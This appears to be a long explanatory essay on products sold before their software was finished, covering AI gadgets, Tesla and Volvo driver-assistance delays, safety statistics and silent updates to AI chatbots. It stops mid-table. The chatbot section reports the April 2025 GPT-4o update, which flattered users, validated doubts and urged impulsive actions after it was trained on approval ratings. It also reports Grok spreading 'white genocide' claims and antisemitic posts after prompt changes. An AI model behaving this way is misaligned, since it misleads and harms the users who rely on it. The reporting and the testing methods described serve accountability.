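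Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, which include every phone in the settlement, so the phones' hardware was not what delayed it. In January 2026, Apple announced that its next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. A company whose own software is not good enough can license another company's and run much of it on servers. Tesla lacked this option because licensing software does not add memory bandwidth to a computer already in a customer's car.

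The release appears to match the 2024 demonstration fairly closely. *Siri AI is Now Available Across iOS 27* (Qureshi, 2026) lists both personal context and awareness of what is on the screen. *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI* (Brome, 2026) describes a Siri that uses messages and calendar events when answering multi-step requests, and Apple apps that can complete more tasks from plain-language instructions. In *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) was enthusiastic after a month with the test version, but his is one reviewer's opinion, and a feature list does not show how often the assistant finds the right email. Federighi had blamed reliability problems for the delay, so a fair comparison would test the 2024 requests on many ordinary phones and count the failures.

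### Devices that are little use without the software

An iPhone 16 with the old Siri was still a good phone, and buyers estimated that the missing function was worth about a twentieth of the price. Some smaller companies have sold devices for which the unfinished software was most of the product.

Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The Pin was a badge with a camera, microphone and small projector, meant to take over much of what people do with a phone. It relied on remote servers for nearly everything. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong, and Humane promised to improve it with updates.

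In February 2025 Humane announced that HP was buying its software, patents and other assets for $116 million, and that the Pins would stop connecting to Humane's servers ten days later, on 28 February. After that, the Pins could still report their battery level but could no longer make calls or answer questions. Humane gave refunds only to customers still within its 90-day return period. Someone who had bought a Pin at launch and subscribed for ten months had paid about $940 and was not eligible for a refund.

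Humane's customers each lost far more than Apple's did, but they were in a weaker position to recover it. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Humane had taken about 10,000 orders. At $699 each, that is about $7 million, a small sum to fight a class action over, and Humane had sold most of what it owned. What customers can recover when a maker runs out of money depends largely on how they paid. Their case was simpler in one respect, because a refund would have solved the problem for most of them, who presumably still had a phone. Tsai points out that an iPhone buyer who returns the phone months later has probably parted with the old one, so a longer return period would not help much.

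Rabbit's R1, a pocket-sized assistant with a small screen, has done better. The company sold it for $199 without a subscription and promised software that would learn to operate apps and websites for the owner. When the first units shipped in April 2024, the R1 worked with only four outside services, among them Spotify and Uber, and reviewers called it unfinished. Rabbit released a test version of a function for teaching the device new tasks in November 2024 and a redesigned operating system in September 2025.

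R1 owners nevertheless depend on Rabbit just as Pin owners depended on Humane. Each request costs the company a little money, and it has no subscription income from the device. If an owner made 20 requests a day at one cent each, Rabbit would spend $73 a year, which would use up the purchase price in less than three years, even before counting the cost of making the device. Rabbit can keep the service running only if requests get cheaper, owners use the device less, or money comes in from somewhere else.

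In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot whose software was unfinished. It cost $20,000 or $499 a month, and the first US deliveries were planned for 2026. NEO could do some simple things by itself, such as opening a door or fetching an object. For chores it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would operate the robot remotely, seeing through its cameras. 1X would use the robots' recordings to train them to do more alone.

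1X was more candid than Apple was in its advertising, since it told customers before they ordered that people would do part of the work. With a remote operator, a buyer can get the laundry folded before the software is able to do it, but a stranger sees inside the buyer's home. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session and could put parts of the home off limits. An owner who refuses remote operators altogether gets only what the robot can do alone.

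The arrangement is also expensive for 1X. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly payment covers about 25 hours of work, with nothing left for the robot. 1X, like its customers, therefore needs the software to replace the operators. If that takes too long, the company can raise the price or cut the operator hours. A customer who rents can then stop paying, but one who has paid $20,000 in advance has much less leverage.

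## Safety features promised for a later update

When a carmaker postpones a safety function, the driver and everyone near the car may be at physical risk until the software arrives, whereas someone who waited two years for the new Siri lost some convenience. Since 2021, Tesla and Volvo have both sold cars with some safety functions promised for later updates, though the danger varied a good deal from case to case.

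### Tesla's removal of radar and ultrasonic sensors

Until 2021 Tesla's cars combined cameras with radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects. That May the company began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. According to Teslarati, Tesla warned buyers that three functions would be temporarily limited or inactive. Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, would work only up to 75 mph and at a longer following distance. Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, and a function that steers a drifting car back into its lane might not work at all. The Driven reported that Tesla promised to restore the functions "in the weeks ahead".

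Automatic emergency braking mattered more, and the Teslas still had it, but in a camera-only version that no independent body had tested. Krisher reports in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (2021) that NHTSA stopped listing emergency braking and three other safety functions for these cars on its website. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, withdrew their top ratings. A Consumer Reports official warned that a feature drivers wrongly believed they had "might not be there when they think it would save their lives".

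The camera system then did well in testing. Tesla Motors Club's *IIHS Test Pushes Consumer Reports to Award Top Pick Status* (2021) shows that the Model 3 regained its ratings at the end of June, about two months after the change. The Model Y regained its rating in December, when IIHS concluded that the new system was better than the old one, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* (2021). Tesla was therefore right about the braking, but its customers had to rely on the company's assurance for two to eight months. The limits on Autosteer lasted longer than a few weeks. Tesla still capped Autosteer at 80 mph on the Model S and Model X when it dropped radar from those cars in February 2022, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla ditches radar, moves to Tesla Vision*.

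In October 2022 Tesla also began removing the ultrasonic sensors, small devices in the bumpers that measure short distances with sound. CarExpert's *Teslas temporarily losing functions with removal of sensors* quotes the company as saying that some features would be missing "for a short period of time" and would return once they reached "performance parity" with existing cars. The waits were longer than that suggests:

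| Function | What it does | Return on cars without the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Park Assist | Warns of nearby objects at low speed | March 2023, after about five months |
| Autopark | Steers the car into a parking space | Early 2024 in the US and Canada, after about a year and a half |
| Smart Summon | Drives the car to its owner | September 2024 in the US, after almost two years |

Owners outside North America waited longer. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Brings New Autopark and High Fidelity Park Assist to Vehicles* reported in 2024 that cars there without the sensors had never had Autopark in any form. Some owners may still be waiting. In August 2026, Tesla's *Park Assist*, a page of its Model S manual, warned that the feature might be inactive until a future update on cars built since about January 2023. The notice may be out of date, but an owner has no easy way to tell.

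In the meantime, drivers still had mirrors, a reversing camera and their own eyesight. According to the manual, they should never depend on Park Assist, which does not detect children or pedestrians. So the missing functions probably caused more scraped bumpers than injuries. The functions later returned, but NHTSA opened an inquiry into the new version of Smart Summon after four incidents in which cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, Fortune (2025) reported.

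Tesla stopped installing the sensors before its cameras could match them, and would switch functions back on only once the cameras did. It could have kept the sensors until then, but leaving them out saved their cost on every car it built in the meantime. Customers went without the functions during the delay, and the company had little reason to hurry.

### The Volvo EX90's lidar

In Volvo's case, by contrast, the car had the sensor but the software for it was late. When Volvo presented the EX90, a large electric car, in November 2022, it planned to fit every one with a lidar above the windscreen, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Volvo said the lidar could detect a pedestrian 250 metres away, and estimated that the technology could cut accidents causing death or serious injury by up to 20%. The lidar was also meant to make unsupervised driving possible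 later.

Software problems delayed Volvo's car, and when deliveries began in 2024, its lidar was collecting data but not yet helping to drive or brake. Volvo said an update would enable the lidar to do so. In November 2025, about a year after the first deliveries, Volvo instead dropped the lidar from new cars and said its supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its obligations. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection the next month, and unsupervised driving was still not available.

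The EX90's cameras, radar and emergency braking worked without the lidar, so owners were about as safe as drivers of comparable new cars. But they lacked the extra protection that Volvo had advertised, which the company estimated to be considerable.

Volvo offered early owners a free retrofit of a more powerful central computer, which Tesla has not done for HW3 owners. But a new computer cannot replace a sensor supplier, and a function that depends on another company's part can fail even if the carmaker's engineers do everything right.

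### The Cybercab's unfinished recovery software

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so the person inside cannot drive it if it gets stuck. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that Tesla would sell "a few" that month and that the software to let owners recover a stuck car was not finished. For now, Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which gives no date for the software.

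A stuck car can be harmless in a car park but very dangerous on a level crossing. Remote staff are a sensible safeguard for a small fleet if the mobile connection works and an operator is free. Those conditions can fail for many cars at once. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some stood blocking junctions.

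The number of requests for help also grows with sales. Suppose each car travels 30 miles a day and needs help once every 1,000 miles. A thousand cars would need help 30 times a day, and a million cars 30,000 times. Tesla can reasonably sell a few Cybercabs before the owners' software is ready, but selling hundreds of thousands would be hard to defend. Musk expects sales to grow during 2027, but 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) gives 2028 for deliveries to individual customers, presumably meaning those beyond the invited ones. It adds that buyers can use the self-driving function only within areas Tesla has set, which should at least keep the cars on roads the company knows.

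### The argument for early release

A company that sells an unfinished safety technology can argue that waiting also kills people. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, is the best-known version of this argument. It compares two policies for vehicles that drive without supervision. One lets companies sell the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the other makes companies wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

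The argument relies on learning. A human driver who makes a mistake learns from it alone, but a developer can use one car's mistake to improve the software in all of them. More cars on the road means more experience, and so faster improvement. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
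| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them. Waiting did about as well only if the vehicles could improve quickly without widespread use, which the two researchers thought implausible. They also acknowledged that one bad crash could turn the public against the technology. Partly for that reason, a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) recommends a middle ground between barely better and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company at the time, which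 RAND disclosed, saying that he had no influence on the work.)

All 500 scenarios gave the same result in large part because of the premise that the vehicle is safer than a human driver on its first day and only gets better. Under that premise, selling it sooner will nearly always save lives. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast vehicles will improve.

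Suppose self-driving cars are released when they are 10% more dangerous than human drivers. About 35,000 people a year were dying on US roads when RAND did this work, so if the cars drove 1% of all miles, they would add about 35 deaths a year. If they eventually drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 25,000 deaths a year. That benefit depends on the cars actually improving. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, her 2017 testimony to Congress, Kalra accepted that one could argue on these grounds for releasing the cars before they are as safe as human drivers.

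The most obvious reason a promised safety update might not reach cars already sold is that their hardware cannot run it. The RAND model includes a setting for whether these cars can be upgraded. If they cannot, as happened with Tesla's HW3 cars, the benefits of better software spread only as people replace their cars, and the average car on US roads is more than twelve years old.

Developers' need to put the public at risk in order to learn is also less clear than it was in 2017. Kalra herself described "shadow mode", in which a human drives while the software decides what it would do, and engineers compare the two, as promising but unproven. Waymo has since improved its vehicles with a fleet that is tiny by carmakers' standards. Developers still need real roads, but fast improvement without widespread sale, an exception RAND considered implausible, now looks more plausible.

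### Who runs the risk

Kalra also told Congress that early users and others on the road would run risks that would benefit later users. The history of airbags shows how unevenly such risks and benefits can be shared. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to airbags, mainly because early designs had to inflate hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. Small women, elderly people and children faced the greatest danger. Airbags saved many thousands of lives over the same years, but mostly those of people outside these groups.

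A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car did not buy it, agree to its terms or get a discount for helping to improve it. But pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and they gain too if the new cars are safer. I think these reasons justify exposing pedestrians to a system that is safer for them as well as for its passengers. They do not extend to a system that starts out less safe, because a pedestrian killed this year does not benefit from lives saved in 2050.

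Of the earlier cases, the RAND argument comes closest to justifying the Cybercab, which has to drive on real roads to improve. It does not justify Tesla removing working sensors, because the company could have collected the same camera data with the sensors still in place. It is hardly needed for the EX90, because an idle lidar made the car no more dangerous than it would have been without one.

### Why 275 million miles are not enough

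Applying RAND's rule requires knowing whether a vehicle is safer than a human driver. The obvious method is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far it would have to be driven.

US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the distance at which a system as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

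n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

If a company's self-driving cars cover about 275 million miles without a death, it can say with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the company needs about 435 million miles to meet the same standard.

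Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles for a system that is 20% safer, or 11 billion for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *The Enemy of Good* proposes releasing systems when they are 10% safer. Putting that figure into the same formulas gives about 22 billion and 51 billion miles. Nobody could drive that far before release, so a regulator could not use road deaths to check whether a system met that standard. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a vehicle had passed such a threshold.

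Waymo has published the most useful data on driverless cars, but CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) points out that the 96 million miles in a December 2025 comparison are too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers would have caused about one death over that distance, so a system no safer than they are would have about a 35% chance of causing none.

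All these calculations assume the system stays the same. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) notes that the RAND distances apply "without software and hardware changes". But companies update self-driving software every few weeks or months. If every update resets the count to zero, a fleet that drives a million miles a day and gets a new version every two months will drive only about 60 million miles on each version.

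A safety record that includes miles driven before an update can hide a fault in the update. For example, a fleet might drive 270 million miles without a death and then receive a faulty update that makes it ten times as deadly as human drivers. There would still be about a 58% chance that nobody died over the next 5 million miles. The company could then truthfully announce 275 million miles without a death, even though the cars on the road were extremely dangerous.

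How much the miles driven on earlier software should count as evidence of a new version's safety depends on what the update changed. If it only corrected a speed limit on a map, nearly all of the earlier evidence still applies. A newly trained neural network can behave differently in any situation, including ones the engineers did not mean to change, so much less of the earlier evidence applies. Developers can replay recorded journeys through the new version before release, send it to a few cars first, and watch for events more common than deaths. These checks are valuable, but assessing safety from them depends on engineering judgement rather than counting miles, and outsiders usually cannot see the data behind that judgement.

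### Tesla's V15 claim and its 10 million miles

According to 凤凰网, Tesla says that version 15 of FSD, released in late November 2026, handles key safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version. A gain that large could be real and easy to detect. If drivers had to step in 100 times per million miles in some situation with the old version and 4 times with the new one, a few million miles of driving would be enough to reveal the difference, and Tesla's fleet covers that distance quickly.

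The figure's significance for safety depends on which scenarios Tesla chose and what it counted as a failure. A system can improve 25-fold at avoiding debris while getting slightly worse at junctions. No one can convert the figure into a death rate, particularly less than two weeks after release and with a human supervising every car.

The driverless record is more informative. Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million miles by December 2026, and its safety report lists no injuries caused, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. In 2016, Susan Paddock of RAND told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is right about deaths but too sweeping about injuries, as her own study shows:

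| | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence | Expected in 10 million miles at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 7.7 | 0.05% |

Almost any competent driver would be expected to drive ten million miles without a death, but doing so without an injury is good evidence that Tesla's robotaxis injure fewer people than average drivers do. However, the national injury rate covers every kind of road and weather, while Tesla's service runs in eight cities in Texas and Florida. The national rate also includes injuries in every crash, regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would have to include people hurt when another driver hit a robotaxi.

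The 10 million miles were also driven on more than one version of the software. For an entirely new version, Tesla would need another 3.9 million miles without an injury to reach the same level of confidence. A thousand cars each driving 150 miles a day could cover that distance in a few weeks. A large fleet can therefore gather enough evidence about injuries between updates, but not enough about deaths.

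### The moral crumple zone

Until a promised safety function arrives, the driver has to make up for its absence in most cars. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position this puts people in. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

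One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, whose reliance on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings, and it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

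Elish's idea has to be applied carefully to Vasquez, who deserved some of the blame because she had been hired to watch the road and was not watching it. Elish argues that blaming the person closest to the controls can end the inquiry before anyone asks why a company built a system that depended on unbroken attention from someone with almost nothing to do. Courts do sometimes consider the company's role. In the 2025 Benavides case, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash.

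Carmakers reply that supervision is a real safeguard, and there is evidence for this. In 2019, MIT researchers studied nearly 19,000 occasions when Tesla owners or their cars turned Autopilot off, and concluded that the drivers had generally stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations. Tesla reports that cars using its driver assistance have about one ninth as many major accidents as the US average. That comparison makes the system look better than it is, because Teslas are newer than the average car and their owners choose when to use it, but the figure would probably not be so low if supervised cars were crashing constantly.

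Two studies that IIHS published in 2024 are less reassuring about attention. In one, people driving a Volvo were more likely to do other things, such as use a phone, when its driver assistance was on. In the other, 14 people drove a Tesla for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They learned to respond faster, but also learned how the warnings worked and fitted other activities between them. The same year, IIHS rated the safeguards that 14 driver-assistance systems use to keep people attentive. It rated only one acceptable and 11 poor.

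Drivers are likely to pay less attention as the software improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, leaving one uncaught mistake per million miles. If an update makes the system ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, there is still one uncaught mistake per million miles and nobody is safer. A company therefore cannot assume that drivers will catch the same share of mistakes after an update.

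Tesla has also relaxed the safeguard of driver supervision. In December 2025 Musk said that FSD would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic, although texting while driving is illegal in most US states. A driver who texts and crashes will find it hard to argue that he was supervising the car. A Cybercab has no controls, so its owner cannot be blamed for failing to take over. The nearest person to blame may be a remote operator who had a few seconds to understand the scene through the car's cameras.

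## AI models that change behind the same name

A Tesla driver can look up which version of FSD the car is running, but people who use an AI model over the internet usually can't look up its version, because the model runs on its maker's servers and can change while keeping the same name. A change to a model or its instructions that leaves the product name the same is an in-place update. Several in-place updates have made widely used chatbots worse, for a few hours to more than a month.

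### How a model changes

When a customer sends a request to a chatbot, the provider's system looks up which model the chatbot's name stands for, adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) before the customer's text, and sends both to a server that runs the model. Filters may check the model's answer before the customer sees it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a provider can change any of these steps without changing the name.

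Makers also keep fixed, dated versions of a model, called snapshots. Developers, who reach models through a programming interface (API) instead of an app, can request a snapshot by name or use a short name that points to a snapshot the maker chooses and can later change. In spring 2026, OpenAI's short name "gpt-4o" apparently still pointed to a snapshot from August 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis compared the configuration codes OpenAI attached to its answers and found that 94% of the codes they saw for that snapshot also appeared under the short name.

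Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a model's behaviour, since it takes only a few lines of text and takes effect with the next request. Further training is slower and alters the model's weights, so it could change every answer.

A provider can also route a request to a different model. Since August 2025, for many users, ChatGPT has chosen between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Even when the model stays the same, its answers can change if the provider moves it to other chips, rewrites the program that runs it, or stores its weights in fewer bits to save money. The provider can also retire a model, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

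| Change | Can the customer see it? | Can the customer refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short name pointed at another snapshot | If the provider announces it | Developers can, by naming a snapshot |
| System prompt edited | Only if the provider publishes the prompt | Not in an app; developers write most of their own instructions |
| Model trained further | If there are release notes | Developers can, by naming a snapshot |
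| Request routed to another model | If the app labels its answers | Sometimes, by choosing a model |
| Serving software changed | Almost never | No |
| Model retired | Yes | No |

A customer can avoid all six by downloading a model with published weights and running it privately, but then has to pay for the hardware and make any repairs.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

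The fault came from further training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

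OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will get good ratings, even if it does so by flattery.

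By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. It edited the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Every user had the old model back within five days of the first release without having to do anything, whereas many owners of recalled cars never bring them in for repair. But OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A user who got enthusiastic support for a bad decision that weekend had little reason to suspect the software.

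### Changes to Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt. Grok then answered unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this went on for several hours.

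xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. It had blamed an unauthorised edit for an earlier incident too, in February, when Grok was told to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

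Less than two months after these promises, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a late 7 July update to the code that supplied Grok with instructions. The update restored old instructions about how to treat users' posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code and reorganised the system.

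Publishing a system prompt is useful, but outsiders can't check that it is the only set of instructions the model receives. The prompt also doesn't explain everything a model does. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation in April tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. That is possible, but a chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next and with the web pages it finds, so a few tests can't establish the cause.

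### Faults around an unchanged Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of poor answers. Anthropic found three faults, all of them in the systems that ran the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
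- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted some answers from three models, for between three days and about a week.
- An error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, disrupted the selection of likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault in Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. The fault affected few requests for most of that month, which helps explain why it lasted so long. Complaints formed no clear pattern because this and other faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and promised more sensitive evaluations.

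Seven months later it had to explain another decline. This one affected Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes:

| Change | In place in 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
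| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session, to save cost | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
| Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Claude Code displayed a notice about the first change and let customers restore the higher setting, but most kept the default. Customers had no such choice about the other two changes. Asking for a particular snapshot of the model would not have helped, because the faults were in the tool wrapped around the model. Developers who used the API directly were unaffected.

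Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the problems, partly because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change masked the bug. The bug also got past human and automated code review. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which gave them some extra use after nearly seven weeks of intermittent trouble.

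A customer would have found it very hard to prove a decline of the size in the last row. If an update lowered the share of tasks a tool completes from 80% to 77%, a customer would need to run about 2,900 separate tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. xAI stopped Grok's glaring failures within a day, but Claude's were subtle enough that the company and its customers spent weeks arguing over whether anything was wrong.

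### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same sets of questions. On one set, which asked the models to work out step by step whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% for the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI openly offered both versions of each model as separate snapshots, so the study compared successive releases and did not detect a secret change.

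Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the first version of the study used only prime numbers. A model gets full marks on such a test by calling every number prime, and none by calling every number composite. They found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first answer to the second. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023).

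*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that a model's capabilities differ from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in an expensive first stage of training, which makers don't repeat for an update. Later training changes which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost capabilities, but accepted that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out.

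The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study in which half the numbers are composite. This partly answers the objection, because always giving the same answer would now score 50%. The March version did much better than that, but the June version did not. The score may have fallen because GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, though it may still have been able to. In March it worked through the steps and wrote 638 characters on average, while in June it wrote about four, usually just "No".

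The distinction matters less to a developer than to a researcher. A program that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day gets worse answers until someone notices and rewrites the prompt. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. He asked how developers could build dependable software on a model that changed in undocumented ways.

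### Testing what an API is serving

Comparing scores on exam questions is expensive and misses many changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the text itself. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers hold the same token. The difference between the two sources is then:

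D = (average matches within the trusted copy's answers) + (average matches within the API's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

If both sources run the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sources match in only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance alone could explain a D of 6, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split produces a D at least that large.

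The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time using 25 prompts and ten answers to each, while limiting false alarms to 5%. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 of them as differing from the weights Meta had published, compared with the one or two expected from false alarms alone.

This works less well for closed models such as GPT or Claude, because the customer has no trusted copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the field, the customer can only compare the API's current answers with its past ones. The customer therefore has to test regularly, starting before anything goes wrong, so the cost of each test matters.

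In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost of detecting model changes about a thousandfold. Some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and tracked these probabilities over time. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, but a lasting shift in their averages indicates a change.

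Researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 services, though they counted only large shifts. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

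*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported token probabilities. The test uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, so a model that used to alternate between two answers starts giving only one.

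In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, this method found eight lasting changes. One had a public explanation. The provider Together AI had recorded in its change log that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to another with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the log would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving the new one.

The table compares the three tests. The accuracy score is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores come from two studies with somewhat different sets of alterations.

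| Test | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
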